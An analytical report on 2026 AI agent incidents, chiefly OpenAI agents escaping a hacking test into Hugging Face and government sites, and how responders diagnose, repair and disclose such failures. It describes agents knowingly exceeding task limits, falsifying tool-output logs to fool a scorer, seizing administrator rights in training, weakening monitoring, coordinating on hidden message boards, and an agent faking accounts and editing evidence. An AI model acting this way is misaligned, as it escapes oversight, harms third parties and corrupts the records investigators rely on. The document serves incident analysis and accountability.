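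To study this, the investigators had Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. In Sol's classification, 97 agents cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited helping fellow agents. When Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. Their account is better supported than OpenAI's on this point, but the two differ only in emphasis.

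OpenAI's agents became interested in the scorer because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way. They had worked out early on how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but this belief kept them from simply submitting them. The Claude models also acted on a false belief, but theirs was about whether the target was part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents expected to be disqualified for how they got the flags, so they knew they were breaking the rules.

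The same belief led agents to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All were small and easy to spot, but the team couldn't exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but the investigators say falsified output did appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log, but OpenAI would have to explain which log it meant.

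The agents falsified entries about what tools had returned, but showed little interest in altering their chains of thought. The falsification therefore does little to weaken the evidence that they knew the attack was out of scope, because that evidence comes from their chains of thought. Their reasoning also indicated that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and rarely mentioned hiding anything from people.

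### How far the set-up contributed

Many of the tasks were impossible, though neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym's creators intended this. The creators estimate that in about 30 to 40% of cases nobody can break into the program through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible, but the link between failing at a task and looking for a way around it is strong.

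Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. There they received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to the improvised board. Other agents had no authority to extend the task, just as the warehouse trainee had none to approve the invented company's deletions. But an agent trained to cooperate might not distinguish another agent's request from an authorized instruction unless its developer had taught it to.

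OpenAI's training records contain its most damaging evidence about the models. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Agents had also been leaving each other messages in the software store since May. The tendency behind the July attack therefore existed before it and outside ExploitGym, although OpenAI describes the attack as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

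Training isn't part of the configuration, so a habit learned in training counts as a cause of misbehaviour. Because OpenAI was both developer and operator, it had to fix both the habit and the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. These admissions are some evidence of misbehaviour, because OpenAI could have blamed only the vulnerability in another company's software and the impossible tasks.

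OpenAI also ran a test that seems to support blaming the configuration. It repeated ExploitGym evaluations with the harness and system prompt that its customers use, and measured how often models compromised systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could be less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. This is good evidence that the customer set-up is safer, but it doesn't show that the research prompt caused the attack, for the same reason that clearer wording didn't settle the dispute over shutdown. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. OpenAI's report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.

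Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such a test on the research model because they had no access to it. An informative experiment would have kept the original prompt but given the agents only solvable tasks. If they had still broken out, the impossible tasks wouldn't have been needed to explain the breakouts. A second could have kept the impossible tasks but let agents report, without penalty, that a task couldn't be done.

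### Did the agents go rogue?

Two specialists disagreed in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* about whether the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denied that it had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that its way out was "to cheat, basically". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called it "definitely rogue" in the sense that a plain instruction to solve a task had led to something "clearly unintended", but he didn't claim that the model had developed malicious goals. Both were commenting on OpenAI's early account, in which a single agent had broken out, and the magazine noted that outsiders needed more information to assess the failure.

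The later evidence supports part of Woodward's reading, since the agents' goals came from the test and its impossible tasks pushed them towards cheating. Newport similarly argued that systems built for ExploitGym are designed to break through restrictions and into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. But OpenAI had asked the agents to use a particular vulnerability, not to obtain flags by any available means, and many of them wrote that they were doing something else. Woodward's remark about cheating also implies that the agents broke the task's rules. Newport is right that hacking skill was the point of the test, but that doesn't make Hugging Face a permitted target.

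Hobbhahn's conclusion fits the evidence better, but an unintended result is not enough to show that an agent went rogue. Nobody at the invented company intended the 380 deletions, yet the agent there followed the rule it had. If unintended results were enough, the Claude research model would also have gone rogue, although it believed a false prompt and stopped when it learned the truth. Hobbhahn also told Scientific American that breaking into an outside firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods, which is a stronger reason. It is close to the competent-person standard, and the transcripts indicate that agents recognised the limit and crossed it anyway.

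Woodward's description fits the early part of the Claude incidents much better than it fits the attack he was discussing. Anthropic had asked the models for an attack, set no limits on where to look for the flag, and told them that nothing they could reach was real. Until the models had reason to doubt that, they were doing what Anthropic had asked.

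## How the unanswered question delays repair

OpenAI stopped its agents long before people agreed on whether they had misbehaved. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records an alert just after noon UTC on 19 July 2026, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On 26 August, it published its analysis of why the agents had behaved as they did.

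Containment can be this quick because, unlike a repair, it works whatever the cause. Responders can still lose time by looking for an explanation first. On 27 June, an earlier alert had led OpenAI's staff to a test whose agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but knowing that the activity came from a test may have reassured them. A week later, the agents' activity brought the store down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

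Some lasting safeguards don't depend on knowing the cause. After two agents weakened an internal monitoring system in October, OpenAI began making monitoring harder to disable while it still had no satisfying explanation for their behaviour, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Different causes need different people

An employee can correct a setting in minutes, as the invented company did when it changed 30 days to 365. Narrowing a permission takes longer, because an administrator has to check which other jobs rely on the same role. To fix a harness fault, a programmer has to find the error, get the correction reviewed and release a new version, and that programmer may work for an outside supplier. If the model is at fault, the operator can switch to another, but only the developer can retrain the faulty one.

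Each of these people can reasonably ask for evidence before starting work. A developer who retrained the model because of an empty lookup would spend weeks on the wrong problem, and might produce a model that asks for approval far too often. But if everyone waits for proof that the fault is theirs, the agent stays switched off or returns to service unrepaired.

In early July, OpenAI repaired its software store but left another part as it was. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained an administrator's control over the store. They took it offline and, by the end of the next day, had removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes and brought a rebuilt store into service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown vulnerability.

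The repair closed the route it was meant to close. But it addressed the incident only as a weakness in software, so the agents' habit of looking for a way out remained. OpenAI couldn't have retrained the model in two days, but recognising that habit would have given it a good reason to keep the tests switched off.

### Which team takes the case

In many companies, a security team handles intrusions, a product team handles faults in the service, and a model team handles how the model behaves. When an agent breaks into a system, the security team may want the model team to explain why, while the model team needs logs that the security team holds. The product team can't decide whether to change the prompt until it hears from one of them.

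OpenAI's handling of another incident shows how much the first label matters. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's agents used DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, as a message board. Researchers traced the activity back to mid-May and counted more than 15,000 edits. Some press coverage claimed that OpenAI first classed this as misalignment rather than a security incident, meaning that the model pursued something its developer didn't intend.

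OpenAI's statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, supports most of that claim. OpenAI wrote that it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment" similar to others it had already shared. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, it followed a traditional security playbook. But the statement doesn't support the word "first", because OpenAI doesn't report later changing the label. Nor does it establish that the label delayed a repair, because it explains why OpenAI didn't disclose the incident, not how quickly OpenAI fixed anything.

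A single event can be both "misalignment" and a "security incident", because the first label is a diagnosis of the agent's conduct and the second describes an effect on somebody's systems. Responders usually know the effect before the cause, so they should use the effect to decide which teams to call.

Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise the board's significance. OpenAI now plans to set triggers based on severity, specify which teams must join a response, and decide in advance who can pause an activity and who can approve resuming it.

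### Saving the evidence before changing anything

A repair alters the system that investigators need to examine. Before anyone changes the order lookup, the invented company has to save the harness code, the settings, the trace and a copy of the order data, or it may never be able to reproduce the incident. Saving all this can take hours if the data is large or a supplier holds part of it.

Delaying repair to preserve evidence can be worthwhile. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. The match helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident, which might have taken longer if someone had deleted the files.

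In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, and then to investigate it and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

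The paragraph requires a provider to notify the authorities but not to get their permission, and the Act allows an incomplete first report, so complying need not take long. The paragraph refers to investigations and doesn't expressly mention emergency repairs. But changing a prompt to see whether the harm stops is both an investigation and an attempted repair, so a cautious provider would notify the authorities first. Suspending the agent and keeping a copy of it would not normally affect the evidence.

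Article 73(6) applies only to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed both the logging duties and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73(6) will probably have little practical effect before then.

### Testing a repair takes many runs

By the rule of three, the invented company needs about 300 harmless runs after a repair to be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 1%. If each run takes 24 minutes and the company can do five at a time, the testing takes 24 hours.

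Repairing the lookup alone would almost certainly fail this test. That repair left 3 harmful runs in 100, so the company should expect about 9 in 300. The company might then reword the prompt as well, but it would have to restart the count because the earlier runs tested a different configuration.

Small losses of quality take even longer to detect. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, telling it to keep answers short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, broader testing showed a 3% drop on one test.

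Statisticians can estimate how many tasks a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks under each prompt is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 60% to 57% would take about 4,200 tasks under each prompt. Testers can use fewer if they run the same tasks under both, but a quick check would probably miss a fall of this size.

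### Whether to diagnose or repair first

Since diagnosis takes time, the invented company might do better to try the repair most likely to work immediately. Suppose its investigators have read only a few of the traces and don't know whether the configuration or the model caused the 32 deletions. Repairing the configuration takes 28 hours, including testing, and changing the model takes 72 hours. Diagnosing the cause by rerun takes 12 hours, and the diagnosis is assumed to be correct.

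Let p be the probability that the configuration is at fault. If the company repairs the configuration first, it always spends 28 hours, and it spends another 72 if the test shows that the repair didn't work:

Repair first = 28 + 72(1 − p)

If it diagnoses first, it always spends 12 hours but then makes only the repair it needs:

Diagnose first = 12 + 28p + 72(1 − p)

The last term is the same in both formulas, so the time needed to change the model doesn't affect the comparison. Diagnosis takes 12 hours and saves 28 whenever the model is at fault, which happens with probability 1 − p. Diagnosing first is quicker on average only if 28(1 − p) is more than 12, which means p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.7, repairing first takes 49.6 hours on average and diagnosing first takes 53.2.

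The company could also change the model first, which takes 72 + 28p hours on average and is faster than diagnosis only when p is below 1/6. Or it could have separate teams prepare and test both repairs at once, which takes 28p + 72(1 − p) hours on average.

| Chance that the configuration is at fault | Repair configuration first | Diagnose first | Change model first | Prepare both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
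| 10% | 92.8 hours | 79.6 hours | 74.8 hours | 67.6 hours |
| 40% | 71.2 hours | 66.4 hours | 83.2 hours | 54.4 hours |
| 70% | 49.6 hours | 53.2 hours | 91.6 hours | 41.2 hours |
| 90% | 35.2 hours | 44.4 hours | 97.2 hours | 32.4 hours |

Preparing both repairs at once is always quickest, but the company pays for work it may not use. It also has to test the two repairs separately, or it might keep a costly new model it doesn't need.

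The company can only guess at p, but a small error matters little near 4/7, where the two main options take almost the same time. The figures would favour diagnosis less if reruns sometimes pointed to the wrong cause. If the model and the configuration were both at fault, the company would need both repairs, which take 100 hours one after the other, and a diagnosis would add 12 hours without saving any.

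### The cost of a wrong repair

So far the calculation assumes that testing always catches a wrong repair before the agent goes back to work. If testing misses it, customers lose more accounts. Let H be the average harm that follows a wrong repair, measured in hours of downtime that would cost the company the same amount. Repairing the configuration first now costs:

28 + (72 + H)(1 − p)

Diagnosing first is then better whenever p is below (16 + H)/(28 + H), which is again 4/7 when H is zero. At p = 0.7, diagnosing first is better if H is more than 12 hours. If an hour without the agent costs the company $500 and each lost customer costs $400, 12 hours of downtime cost as much as losing 15 customers. A wrong repair that led to another night like the first would lose 32 customers, so the company should diagnose first.

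If the deletion tool has a compulsory check, a wrong repair does little damage and H is close to zero. The company can put the agent back to work under the check, try the repair most likely to work, and continue the investigation. But the check depends on accurate order data from a source other than the faulty lookup.

The losses from a wrong repair can be much larger than the cost of downtime. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician had missed one of the eight. Orders with a certain marker activated the new code on seven servers. On the eighth, the same marker activated an old function that Knight had stopped using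 years before, and that function kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But those servers still contained the old function, so the marker activated it there too, and the losses grew. The staff had reason to suspect the new code, since the trouble started with its release. Comparing the configuration in force on each server would have shown that one was different.

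Knight also neglected to contain the problem. The SEC found that its system kept sending millions of orders while staff searched for the source. Before the market opened, the system had sent employees 97 automatic emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them that way. Knight's staff chose the wrong repair even though they had an easier question than an agent's operator would have. Their software contained no AI, so they never had to ask whether a model had misread an instruction.

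### Six faults behind complaints about Claude

Undoing the latest change, as Knight tried to do, is often the quickest repair. Anthropic relied on it in two series of three faults that made its Claude models seem less capable. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the first series, which dates from August 2025. The second affected Claude Code and related products in March and April 2026.

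| Fault | Onset | Fix | What hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | It affected only 0.8% of requests to one model at first |
| A misconfiguration corrupted some output | 25 August | 2 September | Its symptoms overlapped with those of the other faults |
| A compiler bug sometimes excluded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The same prompt could work once and then fail |
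| A lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Nothing, because Anthropic had announced the change |
| A harness bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | It affected only sessions left idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments obscured it |
| A prompt line limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | The first tests didn't detect the loss |

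The model seemed worse to users, but the faults came from settings, server software, harness code and a line of text, and none required Anthropic to retrain a model. Willison (2026) drew the same conclusion about the second series, which he attributed to the harness. A developer that had responded to the complaints by adjusting its training would have lost time without fixing any of the faults.

Complaints began in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month, because the first reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how it distributed traffic made the routing fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic saw complaints rise but didn't immediately connect them to the change. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers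 from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The compiler bug's history went back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. It had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. As at Knight, a reasonable but incomplete diagnosis led engineers to remove something that had been containing another fault.

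Anthropic also declared this fault resolved before it had found every affected model. Willison (2025) quotes its notice of 9 September, which lists the bug as resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the bug had also affected Opus 3. The engineers never managed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution. This was sensible, because undoing it had little downside and waiting for proof could have left users with a faulty model.

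The six fixes took between four days and about five weeks from onset, but these figures don't measure how long uncertainty about the cause delayed repair. In one case, Anthropic knew it had changed a default setting on 4 March. It responded to complaints by making the setting easier to see and change, and restored the old default only after most users had kept the new one and more of them had complained. That delay came from a disagreement about what users should want. The harness bug gives the closest estimate of the delay caused by uncertainty. Of the 15 days between the release and the fix, Anthropic needed more than a week to discover and confirm the cause. But that time included reproducing the bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how long it took to decide whether the model was to blame.

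### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents the Australian government released in November show the response almost day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives these dates, in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
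|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 18 September | The agency forms a team to fix the code | 91 |

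Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day between the breach and the email, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

After the incident, Services Australia had to fix the portal, and OpenAI had to deal with an agent that had gone past the limits of its task. The agency could fix the portal without knowing why the agent had done this. Staff took the portal offline on the day they confirmed the vulnerability, and the Australian Signals Directorate asked OpenAI for more context the next day. When a ministerial adviser asked on 19 September whether the agency had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief replied that its first efforts had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt", which were the right priorities for the owner of a vulnerable portal.

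The agency couldn't repair anything before the email because it didn't know about the breach. For the first 54 days or so, OpenAI apparently didn't know either. It then took at least another 29 days to notify the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Those facts may have included the cause of the agent's behaviour, what it had accessed or whether the vulnerability was real, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is better to inform others "even with partial information".

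A later case suggests that much of the 29 days was avoidable. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June, along with non-public data on past bushfires. It notified the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. That review was enough to establish what the state needed to know, though the second case may have been simpler and OpenAI was by then under much more pressure to act quickly.

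### Months of logs

OpenAI found both Australian breaches by reviewing old records of its agents' activity, and the review is far from finished. In late September, Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the company expected it to take months. By then, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations whose websites its models might have affected. The review goes back to November 2025 and, according to Bot Mutiny, covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, three months would cost at least $45 million.

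OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was prioritising the work by severity and adding resources. This makes sense when nobody can read everything at once, but reviewers can judge severity only from what they have already seen. Services Australia first rated the Medicare breach low impact, though it mattered more to Australia than a quick reading of the log might have suggested. An incident that looks minor may therefore wait a long time for review, while the weakness the agent used stays open to anyone else who finds it.

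Most of the work in the months of review is detection, since OpenAI is looking for incidents it doesn't yet know about. The length of the review therefore doesn't show how long the question of misbehaviour delays repair either. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures that separate the time spent finding an incident, deciding what caused it, and making and testing the repair.

Companies could collect such figures without much extra work. For each incident, they would record when containment was complete, when someone first proposed a cause, when the owner of the faulty part accepted it, and when work on the repair began. If the invented company suspended its agent at 8 a.m. on Monday and the programmers who maintain the lookup started the repair at 8 p.m. on Tuesday, the delay after containment was 36 hours. If diagnosis took 12 of those hours and saving the evidence took another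 four, the company spent the remaining 20 waiting for people to agree whose fault it was.

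## Who holds the evidence and who decides the cause

People often take a long time to agree whose fault an incident was because no single party has all the evidence. The developer, the operator, the tool suppliers and the victims keep separate records, and each may gain or lose from the answer. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosures in August 2026, warns that the parties holding the record have different interests in how people interpret it.

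### What each party can establish alone

| Party | Evidence it usually holds | What it can establish alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Exact model version, instructions its servers added, full chain of thought, training records | Whether the model has shown the same tendency elsewhere | The operator's permissions and intentions |
| Operator | System prompt, settings, permissions, approvals, the harness's trace | Whether the configuration matched what it meant | The full reasoning and any hidden instructions |
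| Tool supplier | Requests received and answers returned | Whether its tool worked as designed | Why the agent made the request |
| User | The request, and the accounts the user opened to the agent | What the user asked for and approved | What else the agent received |
| Victim | Logs of its own systems | What happened to those systems, and when | Whose agent it was, and why it acted |

An operator can often show on its own that a configuration was flawed. The company in the invented example found the ticket that asked for 365 days without outside help. A finding of misbehaviour usually requires evidence from both the operator, which knows what its harness sent, and the developer, which has the agent's full reasoning. If an outside supplier runs the order system, the company also needs that supplier's log to learn where the empty list for customer 20881 came from.

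Victims can know a lot about an attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The public didn't learn whose agents were responsible until five days later, when OpenAI identified its own models. The three organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't detected anything before Anthropic notified them on 27 July.

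Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in both Anthropic's tests and AISI's, but only Anthropic had the model's full reasoning. Because AISI was only the operator, it had summaries from the developers' APIs, which it cautions may be less faithful than the original reasoning. As of early August, AISI couldn't determine when, if ever, the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI would need the full reasoning to find out whether it settles that question.

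Another difficulty in AISI's case was that the agent had altered some of the evidence. It had submitted code to a public project on GitHub and created fake accounts to make the code look popular. After a human reviewer challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Anyone relying on the project's public pages would have seen the edited version. Lowenstein Sandler therefore advises companies to consider whether agents need write access to systems that investigators may later rely on.

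### What each party gains from the answer

The operator, or a contractor that set up the environment, is responsible for the repair and often the bill if the configuration caused the incident, while the developer is responsible if the model did. A developer has a reason to prefer blaming the configuration, because a fault in the model could affect every customer. An operator facing angry customers may prefer to blame the model, although it would then have to explain why it had trusted the model with a deletion tool.

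Each side also holds much of the evidence against itself. The developer has the training records that might reveal a flaw in the agent's behaviour, and the operator has the change history that might reveal a wrong permission. Either can release what helps its case and withhold the rest. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share their findings, and that their methods of analysis are mostly unpublished and not externally validated.

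A company that both develops and operates an agent can't blame a customer, but it still has a reason to prefer blaming the configuration. A wrong permission is a single mistake that an administrator can correct, whereas a model fault raises doubts about a product. Amazon, which both sells and uses Kiro, attributed the December outage to user error. When a contractor is involved, a company can also point to the contractor, as Meta did in naming Irregular. These explanations may be true, but outsiders can't check them without the records, and in these cases one company holds both the developer's and the operator's records.

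OpenAI's acceptance that its models were misaligned carries weight because the admission was damaging, but investigators should also ask how damaging it would have been to admit a flawed configuration instead. A company that sells powerful models may find it less embarrassing to have built an agent that broke out of its environment than to have left that environment unsecured.

### Contracts and liability

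Whether an agent misbehaved or had a flawed configuration may not matter much to a victim at first. Lowenstein Sandler says breach of contract may be the most immediate legal ground when an agent violates a platform's terms. GitHub confirmed such a violation in AISI's case, and a platform can enforce its terms without knowing why the agent broke them. Lowenstein Sandler also lists laws against unauthorised computer access, misrepresentation to real people, and harm that spreads through malicious software packages.

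According to the firm, whether an agent knew it was acting on real systems could still affect how investigators judge foreseeability and the adequacy of supervision. That knowledge doesn't by itself settle any legal test of intent. A finding of misbehaviour wouldn't necessarily excuse the operator. If the developer had warned that its model sometimes exceeds its instructions, a later breach would be easier to foresee, and a court might ask why the operator hadn't added a safeguard.

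The invented company has to answer to its customers whatever went wrong, but the exact cause matters more when companies argue over which of them finally pays. Suppose its contract with the order system's supplier promised that a failed search would return an error. If the supplier's system returned an empty list instead, the company could try to recover its losses from the supplier. If the company's own harness lost the answer, it would have no such claim. If the model disregarded the ban, the company's position would depend on what the developer had promised and how far the contract limited its liability. A finding of "flawed configuration" is therefore too broad to settle who pays.

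Lowenstein Sandler reads the three disclosures as distinct failures with different implications for liability: a breach of containment at OpenAI, an accidental connection at Anthropic and deliberate internet access at AISI. The firm worked from preliminary accounts and cites no court ruling on any of the incidents. It advises companies to pick one important use of an agent and check whether records alone can establish the agent's instructions, configuration, credentials, outside contacts and approvals. It also advises them to check which of those records would still exist after 90 days.

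### Manifold Security's ledger

Outsiders rarely receive enough evidence to check a company's diagnosis. The AI security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents, which held 59 cases on 30 October 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of these cases and the exact model and version in 12%. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

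The ledger covers incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator didn't intend. Both the 380 and the 32 deletions would qualify, so the total doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. It also omits incidents that nobody made public.

The 70-day figure may also be too low for incidents overall. A case from September 2026 could be in the October ledger only if someone disclosed it within two months, so cases disclosed more slowly aren't there yet. METR's separate list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has the same weakness. METR warns that the list relies mostly on public reporting and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept quiet or didn't catch.

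Manifold also has a commercial interest in the result. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) describes it as a startup with an AI detection and response platform, and such products are easier to sell if customers believe developers reveal too little. The figures could still be right, but whether a company has "fully" disclosed a root cause is a matter of judgment, and someone else might count differently.

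Time to disclosure includes the time before anyone noticed the incident, and it differs from time to repair. AISI's agents acted from 25 to 28 July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of an alert on 28 July and published its report on 4 August, ten days after the first action. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found it only through a review in July. A long delay can therefore come from poor detection, a slow investigation or reluctance to publish, and the median time to disclosure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

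The delay still matters for evidence, because an outsider who hears of an incident after 70 days may find that logs kept for only 30 days are gone. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, was a good though imperfect model for disclosures. Such an entry is most useful when it identifies the affected version, which few of the companies in the ledger did.

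### The terms of METR's access to OpenAI

An outside investigation can reduce these conflicts of interest. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood under terms that Wijk and colleagues describe. They reached an agreement on 29 July. The investigators planned two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

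The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by looking for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

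To check this larger set, the investigators randomly picked 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any investigator who relies on evidence that someone else selected could use the same method if there is a second record to compare that evidence with.

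The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

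This choice of questions affected which causes the inquiry could identify. The question OpenAI added allowed investigators to attribute part of the cause to the test, while the one about training could have allowed them to attribute part of it to how OpenAI made the model. Asking about the test was reasonable, since many of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI also published some evidence about training in its report, but the investigators' scope didn't include checking that report, so readers have only OpenAI's account of how the habit developed.

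OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

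OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The disclosure helps, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been different. The same concern applies to Anthropic and AISI, for which Lowenstein Sandler also lists METR as the outside reviewer.

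### Access like an air-accident investigator's

Critics of these terms argue that an inquiry isn't independent when the company under investigation can limit its questions, redact its report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Some want a neutral body to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and legislators to require such inquiries for severe incidents. After an air accident, the Board can take the flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer contribute expertise, but the Board determines the probable cause.

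An equivalent investigator of agents would copy the logs before the company selected any, rerun the incident on the original model and ask about its training. METR and Redwood couldn't do any of this. Their report still contains strong evidence that OpenAI's agents knew they were out of bounds, so OpenAI's right to redact didn't make the report flattering. The critics' objection to the scope is stronger than their objection to the redactions, because the report couldn't answer questions that the investigators weren't allowed to pursue.

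A quick, narrow inquiry also has advantages. The investigators published four weeks after the agreement, while other developers could still use the findings to check their own tests. Air-accident inquiries often take a year or more, and by then a developer may have retired the model. A voluntary arrangement also avoids the new law that a public body would need. A public body would need enough technical staff too, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth.

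Trade secrets and privacy are harder to accommodate. Raw transcripts can give competitors clues about how a developer trains its models. The Hugging Face transcripts came from test runs, but an inquiry into an agent that serves customers would expose what those customers wrote, and they may not have agreed to let outsiders read it.

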